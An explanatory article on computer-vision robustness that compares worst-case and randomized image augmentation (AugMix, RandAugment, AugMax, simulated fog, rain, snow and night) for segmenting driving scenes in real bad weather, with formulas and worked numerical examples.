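# Worst-case versus randomized image augmentation for real fog, rain, snow and night

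## What is being compared, and why on real weather?

Semantic segmentation is the task of giving every pixel of a photograph a class, such as road, car or person. Self-driving cars rely on it, and researchers train most driving models on street photographs taken by day in clear weather. Such models lose much of their accuracy in bad weather and at night. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) tested HRNet, a segmentation network trained on the clear-weather Cityscapes dataset, on photographs of these real conditions. HRNet scores 80.4 out of 100 on Cityscapes, but it scored 44.8 in rain, 38.4 in fog, 35.1 in snow and 20.6 at night. Fog hides part of a scene, but that can't explain most of the drop, because the same network reached 74.7 in fog after training on labelled photographs of bad weather. Presumably, some of that improvement came from having seen Swiss roads through the same camera.

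Labelling one of those photographs took more than three hours on average, so a remedy that needs no new labels is attractive. Augmentation alters existing training images, for instance by shifting their colours or blurring them, and keeps their labels, so that the model learns from a wider range of appearances. Randomized augmentation draws the operations and their strengths at random, without reference to the model. Sampled weather augmentation does the same with simulated fog, rain, snow or darkness. Worst-case augmentation, also called adversarial augmentation, searches the permitted alterations for those that raise the current model's loss most. This search takes computing time, and the dispute is over whether it gives any benefit in real fog that random draws would not.

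### Loss and scores

The loss measures how wrong a prediction is, and training adjusts the model's weights step by step to lower it. For a classifier, which gives a single label to a whole image, the usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. A probability of 82% gives a loss of 0.2, and a probability of 12% gives 2.1. Segmentation models commonly average the same quantity over pixels.

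Published results use other scores. For a class $c$ in a segmentation test, let $TP_c$ be the pixels of that class that the model labels correctly, $FN_c$ the pixels of that class that it misses, and $FP_c$ the pixels of other classes that it wrongly labels $c$. Then

$$\mathrm{IoU}_c=\frac{TP_c}{TP_c+FP_c+FN_c},\qquad \mathrm{Acc}_c=\frac{TP_c}{TP_c+FN_c}.$$

Mean intersection over union (mIoU) averages IoU over classes, and mean class accuracy (mAcc) averages per-class accuracy. Suppose 100 pixels are road, and the model finds 80 of them but also labels 40 pixels of pavement as road. Its accuracy on road is 80%, but its IoU is 80/140, or 57%, because IoU also counts the false positives in the denominator. mAcc is therefore never below mIoU, and the size of a gain in one is a poor guide to the size of a gain in the other. Averaging over classes also gives rare classes the same weight as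 common ones. An older network that Sakaridis and colleagues tested across all four conditions scored 71.9 on road and 18.8 on wall, and its mIoU was 38.0.

Classification work mostly uses simulated corruption benchmarks, which are clean test sets degraded by software. The best known is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built by applying 15 types of corruption, fog and snow among them, at five severities to the ImageNet test photographs. Corruption accuracy is the share of these degraded images that a model classifies correctly. Mean corruption error (mCE) compares a model's errors with those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, then

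$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},$$

and mCE is the mean of the 15 values. Lower is better. The mCE of 76.7 that Hendrycks and Dietterich report for ResNet-50, a standard classifier, means that its error rate is on average about 77% of AlexNet's. It does not mean that ResNet-50 gets 77% of the images wrong.

The choice of score affects which improvements look large. If AlexNet errs 90% of the time on one corruption and 60% on another, removing six percentage points of error lowers CE by 6.7 points on the first and 10 on the second, although both count equally towards corruption accuracy. Some papers, such as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020), avoid this problem by giving the plain average error next to mCE. A better classifier also tends to have a better mCE, even if corruption raises its error just as much. Hendrycks and Dietterich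 therefore define a relative version that first subtracts the error on clean images, and on that measure ResNet-50 showed almost no improvement over AlexNet.

### The two training objectives

Write $x$ for a training image, $y$ for its label, and $G(x,\delta)$ for the image after an alteration with parameters $\delta$ (which operation, how strong, how dense the fog). Let $\ell$ be the loss and $\theta$ the model's weights. Randomized augmentation minimises the expected loss over alterations drawn from a distribution $r$:

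$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\,\ell\big(G(x,\delta),y;\theta\big)\Big].$$

Worst-case augmentation minimises the largest loss over a permitted set $\Delta$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\,\ell\big(G(x,\delta),y;\theta\big)\Big].$$

Both objectives average over the training images, but for each image, randomized augmentation uses the expected loss over alterations and worst-case augmentation uses the maximum. The expected loss depends on how often each alteration comes up, so making dense fog twice as common changes the objective. Frequency has no effect on the maximum, which depends only on which alterations are in $\Delta$, so where the designer sets the limits of $\Delta$ matters a great deal.

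Suppose one image can be altered in four equally likely ways, and the current model's losses on the altered images are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 2.1. Minimizing the average loss, 0.8, gives each altered image a quarter of the weight in the update, while minimizing the worst-case loss, 2.1, uses only the fourth image. If training lowers that image's loss to 0.3 and the other losses stay about the same, the third image becomes the worst, and the next worst-case update uses only that one.

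The average objective gives the hard image more influence than this suggests. With the logarithmic loss, each image pulls on the correct label's score with a strength of one minus the probability that the model already gives that label. The pulls for the four images are 0.18, 0.33, 0.39 and 0.88, so the hard image supplies about half of the total even when all four have equal weight. Randomized training usually draws one alteration at a time, so the hard image appears in about a quarter of the draws and has a large effect when it does.

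The objectives can also rank two models differently. A second model with a loss of 1.0 on all four images is worse on average (1.0 against 0.8) but much better in the worst case (1.0 against 2.1). The better choice for a driver depends on how often real road conditions resemble the fourth alteration.

### Between the average and the maximum

Finding the alteration that maximizes the loss usually takes too much computation. Worst-of-$k$ sampling approximates it by drawing $k$ alterations at random, computing the loss on each, and training on the one with the highest loss. With $k=1$ this is randomized augmentation, and as $k$ grows it approaches an exhaustive search. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, used it with $k=10$ for small rotations and shifts of ImageNet photographs. Their worst-of-10 model correctly classified 73.2% of randomly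 rotated and shifted test images, against 68.6% for a model trained with random rotations and shifts. When a grid search picked the most damaging transformation for each test image, the figures were 52.8% and 32.9%. The worst-of-10 model was therefore more accurate even on random transformations, but it took about six times as long to train, because every training step needs ten evaluations of the model to find the worst image. The comparison does not include a randomly augmented model given the same training time.

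In the same experiments, the worst case found depended on the search method, so a method that claims to train on the worst case trains only on the worst one its search finds. Gradient ascent, which follows the slope of the loss uphill, is the standard search method for adversarial pixel noise, but over rotations and shifts it got stuck on minor peaks. Against an ordinary ImageNet model, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 63.1%, whereas ten random tries lowered it to 47.8% and the grid search to 31.4%.

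Other objectives interpolate between the average and the worst case. In *Robustness between the worst and average case*, Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021) replace the inner operation with a $q$-norm of the loss $\ell$ over alterations $\delta$, $\big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta}[\ell^q]\big)^{1/q}$. This is the average at $q=1$ and approaches the maximum as $q$ goes to infinity. The norm is hard to estimate at large $q$ because random draws seldom hit the few alterations that dominate it. For training at intermediate $q$, the paper reports only preliminary results on small images.

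In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) set a tolerance $\rho$ and find the lowest loss level that at most a share $\rho$ of alterations exceed. This criterion ignores the rare alterations with the highest losses. Because the level is hard to optimise, they instead minimise an upper bound on it, the mean loss over the worst share $\rho$ of alterations (conditional value at risk, a measure from finance). In the example, with a tolerance of one quarter, the original criterion ignores the image with loss 2.1, but minimising the bound means training only on that image.

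| Inner objective | Value in the example | Weight on the image with loss 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.80 | 25% |
| Worst of 2 draws (expected, no repeats) | 1.28 | 50% |
| Worst of 3 draws (expected, no repeats) | 1.70 | 75% |
| $q$-norm, $q=2$ | 1.10 | 66% |
| $q$-norm, $q=10$ | 1.83 | nearly 100% |
| Level that at most a quarter of alterations exceed | 0.50 | 0% |
| Mean of the worst half | 1.30 | 50% |
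| Maximum | 2.10 | 100% |

Training for something between random and worst-case perturbations can work well. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Robey and colleagues measured the share of test images that a model classified correctly under at least 99% of random pixel perturbations. Their model, trained this way, scored 88.6%, compared with 82.3% for a standard adversarially trained model and 79.2% for one trained with random perturbations. It also had 93.8% accuracy on clean images, compared with 84.4% for the adversarially trained model. Under deliberate attack, however, its accuracy was only 0.7%, compared with 47.1%. That weakness matters less for weather, which is not a deliberate attack, but none of these tests involved weather.

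### The case for each side

The argument for random sampling is that it covers the whole range of alterations, needs no search, and keeps any one extreme image from determining the update. If the fourth image in the example were fog so thick that nothing remained visible, no training could lower its loss, and the worst-case objective would use every update on it. The argument for adversarial search is that most random draws are wasted. A model that already handles light haze learns little from more of it, while the search finds alterations the model still handles badly.

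In *AugMax*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) call these two qualities diversity and hardness. Diversity is the range of appearances the training images cover, and hardness is the current model's loss on the altered images, which changes as the model learns. The researchers plotted a CIFAR-10 network's internal features for images of three classes. Images from AugMix, which mixes randomly chosen operations, spread widely, but few came near the boundaries between classes. Images with adversarial pixel noise clustered along those boundaries. Wang and colleagues conclude that training needs both qualities. The plot is limited evidence for this, because pixel noise is a narrow set of alterations, and a search over fog, blur and colour may not produce the same clustering.

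The rarer the hard cases are, the more an adversarial search can add to random sampling. Pixel noise has thousands of dimensions, and random draws almost never find the harmful directions. Rice and colleagues measured an average loss of 0.45 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 model under random noise and 18.1 under an adversarial search within the same limits. Rotation and shift have only three parameters, and ten random tries were enough to seriously hurt performance. A weather simulator with a handful of settings for density and brightness seems closer to rotation and shift. If so, random sampling will find most of the hard cases, and pixel-noise results probably overstate what adversarial search can add for weather.

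### Why real weather has to decide

Worst-case training has a theoretical advantage for weather because nobody knows how often each density of fog will occur where a car drives. If every real foggy photograph were a permitted alteration of some clear one, the worst-case objective would be an upper limit on the average loss in fog, whatever those frequencies were. The average objective gives no such limit unless its distribution $r$ matches the real one.

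Real weather may lie outside both the set that the worst-case search explores and the distribution that the random draws come from. Snow, for example, covers the ground as well as filling the air. Sakaridis and colleagues found that road and pavement were hardest to segment in snow, probably because snow cover makes them look alike. Changing the contrast or simulating flakes in the air doesn't reproduce that cover. When test images fall outside the permitted set, the upper limit no longer applies, and random sampling covers the wrong conditions.

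Robustness only sometimes carries over to image alterations that were absent from training. Engstrom and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 model trained against worst-case pixel noise on random rotations and shifts. It scored 58.3%, slightly below an ordinary model's 60.9%. But Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence designed against adversarial pixel noise made a classifier's predictions much steadier under common perturbations, even though attackers had already bypassed it. Both results would have been hard to predict from the objectives alone.

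ImageNet-C cannot show which approach works better in real weather, because its fog is a random cloud texture that a program lays over the photograph. A zero-shot test can, because it uses photographs of real bad weather and a model trained on no images from that test domain. Ideally, the two approaches would also share one set of alterations and differ only in how they choose among them. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) comes close to that design. It trains a generative network to turn clear images into, say, snowy ones, then chooses the network's settings in one of three ways: at random, by taking the worst of $k$ random settings, or by gradient ascent. However, the worst-of-$k$ version is a weaker search because it picks the draw with the highest total loss over a whole batch rather than the worst draw for each image. The generative network also learns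 from unlabelled pictures of the bad weather, so a test on pictures from the same source is not zero-shot.

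## How do random mixing and sampled weather make training images?

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) designed *AugMix* for image classifiers. They wanted more variety than single operations give, but a long sequence of operations soon makes a photograph unrealistic. AugMix therefore averages several lightly altered copies of the image. It is the randomized method closest to the adversarial ones, because AugMax keeps its procedure but searches for some of the numbers that AugMix draws at random.

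### AugMix step by step

For a training image $x$, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Draw three operations at random, for instance a rotation, a sideways shift and posterizing (which reduces the number of brightness levels). Draw a strength for each one that has a strength setting.
2. Apply only the first operation, the first two, or all three, with equal probability. The result is the output of one augmentation chain. Do the same twice more, starting from the original image each time, to get $c_1(x)$, $c_2(x)$ and $c_3(x)$.
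3. Draw three weights $w_1,w_2,w_3$ that add up to one. AugMix uses a Dirichlet distribution for this, with settings that make every such set of weights equally likely. Average the three outputs with these weights.
4. Draw a number $m$ between 0 and 1, all values being equally likely, and blend the average with the original.

In symbols,

$$x_{\text{aug}}=\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,c_i(x),\qquad x_{\text{mix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\,x_{\text{aug}}.$$

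A grey pixel might have a value of 100 on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The first chain rotates the image, which moves a neighbouring pixel of value 180 into this position. The second chain shifts the image, bringing in a pixel of value 215, and then solarizes it, which inverts bright values and turns 215 into 40. The third chain posterizes the original 100 down to 64. With weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the average is 0.5 × 180 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.3 × 64, or about 117. If $m$ is 0.4, the final value is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 117, or about 110. The mixture therefore changes the pixel by about 10, although the first chain alone changed it by 80.

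On average, AugMix keeps half the weight on the original image, so the results remain recognizable. This mixing also keeps most of them fairly easy for the model to classify, which may be why Wang and colleagues found so few AugMix images near the boundaries between classes.

This procedure is harder to apply to segmentation, where every pixel has its own label. A small rotation leaves a classifier's label correct, but it can make pixel labels wrong. In the example, the 180 and the 215 came from neighbouring positions, which might show pavement where the original pixel shows road. A program that rotates one image can rotate the label map to match, but no single rotation matches an average of three copies that have moved in different directions. A segmentation version of AugMix has to drop the geometric operations or accept some wrong labels near the edges of objects.

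### The consistency loss

AugMix also changes the loss. At each training step it makes two mixed versions of the image, and the model predicts class probabilities for the original and for both mixtures. Call these predictions $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their average $M$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much the three disagree:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p_0,p_1,p_2)=\frac13\sum_{j=0}^{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_j\,\|\,M),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,M)=\sum_{c}p(c)\ln\frac{p(c)}{M(c)}.$$

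The full training loss is

$$\ell(p_0,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_0,p_1,p_2),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much consistency counts. Suppose there are two classes and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the original, 0.7 on one mixture and 0.5 on the other. The average is 0.7, the three KL terms are 0.116, 0 and 0.087, and the divergence is 0.068. It would be zero if all three predictions agreed.

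In this loss the label $y$ applies only to the original image. The mixed images affect training only through how much their predictions differ from the original's and from each other, whereas both objectives in the previous section compare the prediction on an altered image with the label. A ruined image is also less likely to dominate an update, because the divergence among three predictions can't exceed $\ln 3$, about 1.1, while the logarithmic loss on an unrecognizable image can grow without limit.

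The consistency term is separate from the mixing and could be added to other kinds of augmentation. Hendrycks and colleagues tested its effect on CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of the CIFAR-10 test set. A network trained on mixed images misclassified 13.1% of the corrupted images without the term and 11.2% with it. They also report that a version with only one mixed image did worse, and that adding a third helped only marginally. The term requires the model to process three images at each step instead of one. When AugMix beats ordinary training, the images, the loss and the extra processing may all have contributed.

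### The operations AugMix leaves out

Hendrycks and colleagues took their operations from an earlier method, AutoAugment, but removed contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout (which blanks out part of the image) because these may overlap with the corruptions in the ImageNet-C benchmark. They also added no noise or blur. The benchmark's 15 corruptions are therefore new to a model trained this way, which makes the benchmark a fairer measure of robustness to unfamiliar changes.

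Fog lowers contrast and night lowers brightness, so the contrast and brightness operations that the published AugMix excludes look like two of the most useful for foggy or dark roads. There is no reason to exclude them when testing on real photographs. If AugMix loses to a method that includes them, the difference may come mostly from the list of operations rather than from how each method chooses among them.

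### RandAugment and TrivialAugment

*RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) uses a list of 14 operations, one of which leaves the image unchanged. For each image, it draws $N$ operations, each with equal probability, and applies them one after another. With $N=2$, there are 14 × 14 = 196 possible sequences. It does not mix the result with the original image or use a consistency loss.

RandAugment uses one fixed strength, $M$, for all operations and all images. Researchers choose $N$ and $M$ by training with several combinations and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on validation images, which are labelled but held back from training. For CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Cubuk and colleagues tried two values of $N$ and four of $M$. On CIFAR-10, they found that larger networks and larger training sets worked best with stronger distortions, so a strength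 tuned for one model may be too weak for another.

*TrivialAugment* (Müller and Hutter, 2021) removed the tuning as well. It applies one operation to each image, at a strength drawn uniformly from 31 levels. Training therefore includes mild and severe versions of every operation, whereas RandAugment trains at a single strength. On clean ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50 trained with TrivialAugment reached 78.1% accuracy (± about 0.3 points), compared with a published 77.6% for RandAugment. Random strengths therefore did not reduce accuracy in clear conditions, and they seem a sensible choice for weather, where nobody knows the right strength in advance.

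### AutoAugment's search for helpful images

AutoAugment searches for augmentations that improve validation accuracy, not for ones that make images harder. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2018) trained a controller network to propose augmentation policies. Each policy has five sub-policies, and each sub-policy is a pair of operations with their own strengths and probabilities of use. For example, one sub-policy might shear the image sideways with a probability of 0.9 and then invert its colours with a probability of 0.8. To score a policy, the researchers trained a small "child" network on images altered by it and used the child's validation accuracy as the controller's reward. The controller gradually proposed policies that produced more accurate networks. The search tried about 15,000 policies per dataset and took an estimated 5,000 GPU hours for CIFAR-10 and 15,000 for ImageNet.

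When the search ends, the five best policies supply 25 sub-policies, and the final model trains on images each altered by one of these, chosen at random. AutoAugment isn't adversarial either, because its search rewards high accuracy, whereas an adversarial search rewards alterations on which the model does badly. AutoAugment's policy also stays fixed during the final training, so it can't respond to what the model has learned.

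The search finds alterations suited to the validation images. On CIFAR-10 it mostly selected colour operations, and on photographs of house numbers it favoured geometric ones. The validation images came from the same datasets as the training images, so nothing in the search directly rewarded operations that help in fog.

### Fog and the need for depth

Sampled weather augmentation uses knowledge of the test conditions that none of these general methods have. For fog that knowledge takes the form of an equation. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, used the standard optical model of daytime fog to add fog to Cityscapes photographs:

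$$I=J\,t+A\,(1-t),\qquad t=e^{-\beta d}.$$

Here $J$ is the pixel's value in clear weather, $d$ is the distance in metres from the camera to the surface, and $A$ is the atmospheric light, the brightness of the fog. The transmission $t$ is the share of the surface's light that reaches the camera, and the fog replaces the rest with its own light. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how thick the fog is.

If $\beta=0.02$ per metre and a surface is 100 metres away, $t=e^{-2}$, or about 0.135. With $J=80$ and $A=200$, the foggy pixel is 80 × 0.135 + 200 × 0.865, or about 184, so a dark grey surface looks nearly as bright as the fog. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which $t$ falls to 5%, which is about 150 metres here. They define fog as visibility below one kilometre, so $\beta$ in fog is at least about 0.003 per metre.

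Sakaridis and colleagues made five versions of their foggy dataset, with visibilities from about 600 metres down to 50. Sampled augmentation can draw the fog density $\beta$ from such a range for each image, and a worst-case method can search the same range. A clear-weather segmentation model lost accuracy rapidly as the simulated fog thickened, so the search would mostly return the densest fog allowed and may hardly be needed. Models trained on one density of simulated fog stayed fairly accurate in thinner simulated fog and got worse in thicker fog, which favours training on dense fog. But on real fog photographs, training at $\beta=0.02$ gave a lower mIoU than training at 0.01 (36.1 against 37.8).

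The distance $d$ matters because fog hides far objects more than near ones. The table shows two surfaces with clear-weather values of 80 and 120, again with $\beta=0.02$ and $A=200$. The last row uses a uniform haze, which has the same transmission at every distance.

| Distance | Transmission $t$ | Darker surface | Lighter surface | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.82 | 102 | 135 | 33 |
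| 50 m | 0.37 | 156 | 171 | 15 |
| 100 m | 0.14 | 184 | 189 | 5 |
| 200 m | 0.02 | 198 | 199 | 1 |
| Uniform haze, any distance | 0.50 | 140 | 160 | 20 |

Rendered fog leaves the car ahead clear while hiding the buildings at the end of the street, whereas uniform haze fades both equally. In the last row, uniform haze turns every pixel into $0.5J+100$, which lowers contrast and raises brightness. RandAugment already has operations for contrast and brightness, so uniform haze probably adds little to it.

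An ordinary photograph doesn't record distance. Cityscapes has a second photograph of each scene from a camera mounted beside the first, and the shift between the two views gives an estimate of depth. Sakaridis and colleagues repaired the large holes and errors in that estimate by dividing each photograph into about 2,000 patches of similar colour and fitting a flat plane to the depths in each reliable patch. They gave each unreliable patch the plane of a nearby patch with a similar colour. A neural network can also estimate depth from a single photograph. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) uses the network MiDaS to add distance-dependent fog to ImageNet photographs.

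Simpler recipes don't use depth information. Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, built their image augmentations with two software libraries, Albumentations and Kornia. Their fog recipe washes out the colours, shifts them towards blue and overlays 2,000 soft, semi-transparent blobs at random positions, so the haze varies across the image but not with distance.

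Simulated fog is not fully realistic even when the depth is accurate. The equation assumes equally thick fog everywhere and one value of $A$ for the whole scene, which is generally valid only by day. It also keeps the lighting of the original photograph, so fog looks wrong in a scene with sharp shadows. Because most Cityscapes scenes have clear skies, Sakaridis and colleagues selected overcast scenes in which the program had correctly taken $A$ from the sky, and only 550 of the 3,475 finely labelled images qualified. They skipped this selection for a larger set of 20,000 images, accepting less realistic fog in return for more variety. *A-BDD* (Assion, Gressner and colleagues, 2024) points out that the method also leaves out the halos that fog forms around lamps.

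### Rain

Rain needs two effects. Most drops are too far away to fill even one pixel, and together they act like thin fog. Near drops appear as streaks. Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020), in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, rendered both. For the distant drops they use

$$t=e^{-0.312\,R^{0.67}\,d},$$

where $R$ is the rainfall in millimetres per hour and $d$ is now in kilometres. At 50 millimetres per hour, 65% of the light from a surface 100 metres away still arrives, against 14% in the fog example. For the near drops, a physics simulator works out where each one falls and how far it moves during the exposure. The program then picks a matching streak from a library of streak images, adjusts its brightness to the surrounding light and adds it to the photograph. A sampler can vary $R$ from drizzle to storm.

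Shapiro and colleagues use a method that needs much less computation. They darken the image, wash out its colours, and add up to three groups of 100 to 500 short slanted lines. They also add some blur and a few soft spots to represent drops on the windscreen.

Neither method makes the road look wet. Tremblay and colleagues say their physical rendering ignores wetness, reflections and clouds, and so may miss the overall look of a rainy scene. For segmentation, these missing effects may matter more than the rain streaks, because a wet road reflects cars, lamps and sky, and a model can label a reflection as the object itself. In A-BDD, Assion and colleagues added road reflections, puddles and drops on the lens, using estimated depth to work out what each patch of road would reflect. Their methods work only for daytime scenes.

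### Snow

Snow overlays mostly simulate flakes in the air. The ImageNet-C program smears a grid of random numbers in one direction to imitate falling flakes, then lays this pattern and an upside-down copy of it over the photograph. *Cold Diffusion* (2022) adapts this procedure, with separate settings for how heavy the snow is and how windy it looks. *DesnowNet* (2017) uses about 5,800 masks of falling snow, made in Photoshop for a snow-removal network. *Event-Based De-Snowing for Autonomous Driving* (2025) first hazes the background with the fog model and then adds the flakes.

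None of these overlays puts snow on the ground. Shapiro and colleagues try to imitate lying snow by overexposing the bright parts of the image. But snow settles on dark asphalt as readily as on pale concrete, and this method will tend to leave the asphalt bare.

### Night

The simplest way to simulate night is to darken the photograph. Gamma correction does this by raising each pixel's value, as a fraction of 255, to a power. Shapiro and colleagues use a power of 2.3, which turns a value of 200 into about 146 and a value of 80 into about 18. They also darken the sky, mute the colours and shift them away from blue.

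Darkening a daytime photograph doesn't add the lights that would be on at night, so the image has no headlight glare, pools of light on the road or lit windows. Real night photographs also contain much more sensor noise, because the camera has to amplify a weak signal. *Day-to-Night Image Synthesis for Training Nighttime Neural ISPs* (2022) presents a method that removes the daylight colour cast, lowers the exposure, places several coloured lights in the scene and adds noise. However, the method starts from minimally processed sensor data, so it doesn't apply directly to ordinary photograph files. Its lights are also soft bright spots that don't follow the shapes of the objects real lamps would illuminate.

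### Translation by generative models

Generative models can produce many of the effects that these renderers miss. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network makes images while another is trained to tell them from real ones. Given many clear and many rainy photographs, a GAN can learn to turn one kind into the other without pictures of the same street in both conditions. "Adversarial" refers to the contest between the two networks, not to a search for images that are hard for the segmentation model.

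Tremblay and colleagues found that GANs are good at rendering wet surfaces, cloud and general gloom. But GANs are harder to control, because ordinary GAN translation has no setting for the rainfall rate. The team therefore used a GAN to make the scene look wet, then added simulated rain on top.

Translation can also make the labels wrong. If the model paints over a pedestrian or invents a car, the old label map no longer fits the new image. Shapiro and colleagues had this problem with a diffusion model, which builds an image by gradually removing noise. It added convincing snow and wet-road reflections to computer-generated street scenes, but invented details and distorted small objects. They therefore blended each output with its source image, giving the output 90% of the weight on buildings and 10% on cars. They then used the blends to train a GAN that adds weather to real photographs.

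Translation usually needs example pictures of the weather, which can rule out a zero-shot test. Shapiro and colleagues mostly avoided this by learning from simulated scenes. But they matched the colours of the blended images to sets of 20 unlabelled bad-weather photographs from ACDC, the dataset they later tested their models on.

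## How do AugMax and adversarial policies find harder images?

AugMix, RandAugment and the weather renderers all produce images without checking how well the current model handles them. AugMax, by Wang and colleagues, adds that check to AugMix. It still picks the operations, strengths and chain lengths at random, but it chooses the chain weights and the blend with the original image by gradient ascent on the model's loss. Other worst-case methods search over the operations, their strengths, or the weights of a neural network that redraws the image.

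### The search inside AugMax

For each training image $x$ with label $y$, AugMax proceeds as follows.

1. Draw three augmentation chains as in AugMix and apply them to the image. The outputs $c_1(x)$, $c_2(x)$ and $c_3(x)$ stay fixed for the rest of the search.
2. Draw a starting blend $m$ between 0 and 1, and three starting numbers $p_1,p_2,p_3$, which may be negative. Turn these numbers into chain weights with the softmax function, $w_i=e^{p_i}/\sum_j e^{p_j}$.
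3. Mix the images and compute how the model's loss would change if $m$ or any $p_i$ rose slightly.
4. Move $m$ and each $p_i$ by 0.1 in the direction that raises the loss. If $m$ leaves the range from 0 to 1, put it back at the nearest end.
5. Mix again with the new values. Stop if the model now misclassifies the result. Otherwise return to step 3, up to a fixed number of steps.

The softmax keeps the weights positive and makes them add up to one, so the search can change the $p_i$ freely. The mixing formula is the one from AugMix,

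$$g(x;m,w)=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,c_i(x).$$

Leaving aside some extra terms in the training loss, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{c\sim r}\Big[\max_{m,\,p}\ \ell\big(g(x;m,\mathrm{softmax}(p)),y;\theta\big)\Big].$$

AugMax combines the two objectives from the first section. It averages over the chains, drawn at random from $r$, and takes the worst case only over the ways of mixing them.

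Because the chain outputs are fixed, the search never has to differentiate an image operation. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing slopes in a neural network, gives the slope $s$ of the loss with respect to every pixel of the mixture. Then

$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial p_i}=(1-m)\,w_i\;s\cdot\Big(c_i(x)-\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x)\Big),$$

where the dot means multiplying pixel by pixel and adding up. A chain gains weight if its output differs from the current average in a direction that raises the loss. This is convenient for operations such as posterizing, which turns a smooth range of brightness into steps and so has a slope of zero almost everywhere. Gradient ascent on the posterizing strength itself would get nowhere.

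Wang and colleagues allow at most five steps in their experiments, although their example commands for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 set the limit at ten. The stopping rule ends many searches sooner. An untrained classifier with ten classes gets about nine images in ten wrong, so early in training most searches stop after one step and the mixtures stay close to random. As the model improves, the searches lengthen and the mixtures gradually become harder.

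Because of the stopping rule, AugMax also usually finds a mixture just hard enough to make the model misclassify the image, rather than the worst one. This probably helps with ruined images, since the model is likely to misclassify an unrecognizable image immediately, and the search then stops before making it worse. But the rule requires the prediction for each image to be either right or wrong. In segmentation, the model nearly always gets some pixels wrong, so a segmentation version would need another criterion, such as stopping when the share of wrong pixels reaches a limit.

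### How far the search can move

Suppose the search starts at $p=(0,0,0)$, so each chain has a weight of one third, and the slopes stay at $(0.6,-0.1,-0.5)$. Plain gradient ascent with a step size of 0.1 adds $(0.06,-0.01,-0.05)$ to $p$ at each step. After ten steps, $p$ is $(0.6,-0.1,-0.5)$, and the weights are about 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18.

The published algorithm uses only the sign of each slope, so each step moves every $p_i$ by the full 0.1, however small its slope. Ten steps take $p$ to $(1,-1,-1)$, and the search moves further.

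| Steps | Weights with plain gradient steps | Weights with sign steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.44, 0.31, 0.25 | 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.55, 0.27, 0.18 | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 |

Even with sign steps, a single step can change the ratio of two chain weights by a factor of at most $e^{0.2}$, or 1.22. Five steps can change it by a factor of up to 2.7 and ten by up to 7.4, so the two chains that lower the loss still supply about two fifths of the average after five steps and a fifth after ten. The blend weight $m$ is less restricted, because five steps of 0.1 can take it from 0.5, its average starting value, to 0, which removes the original photograph from the mixture. Much of the added hardness may therefore come from showing less of the original.

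A longer search would still reach only a limited range of images, because it can adjust only three numbers, the blend and two of the weights. The third weight follows from the other two. In the pixel example from the previous section, the original value was 100 and the chains gave 180, 40 and 64, so every mixture gives that pixel a value between 40 and 180. If the random draw produces three mild chains, all their mixtures are mild too, and no choice of $m$ and $w$ can add fog to an image unless at least one chain contains something like it.

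In such a small space, gradient ascent may be unnecessary. For a linear classifier with the logarithmic loss, the loss over all these mixtures is highest at one of the four unmixed images, so computing four losses would find the maximum. Deep networks aren't linear, but a few random mixtures could well include one nearly as hard as the one AugMax finds. For rotations and shifts, Engstrom and colleagues found that ten random tries lowered accuracy more than 200 gradient steps did.

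### Random mixing in the AugMax loss

AugMax training also uses an ordinary AugMix image. Write $x^*$ for the mixture that the search returns, $x_{\text{mix}}$ for a random AugMix mixture of the same photograph, and $f$ for the model's predicted probabilities. The loss for one photograph is

$$\tfrac12\big[\ell(x,y;\theta)+\ell(x^*,y;\theta)\big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}\big(f(x),f(x_{\text{mix}}),f(x^*)\big).$$

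The last term is the consistency loss from AugMix, with the hard image replacing one of the two random ones. A model trained with AugMax therefore still learns from randomly mixed images at every step, so its results can't be attributed to adversarial search alone.

The consistency term can easily be the larger part of the loss. Wang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 12 on ImageNet and to 10 on most of the smaller datasets. In the earlier two-class example, the model gave the correct class probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and the divergence was 0.068. If these are the predictions for the original, the random mixture and the hard mixture, the consistency term is 0.68 at $\lambda=10$. The label losses are 0.105 for the original and 0.693 for the hard mixture, and half their sum is 0.40.

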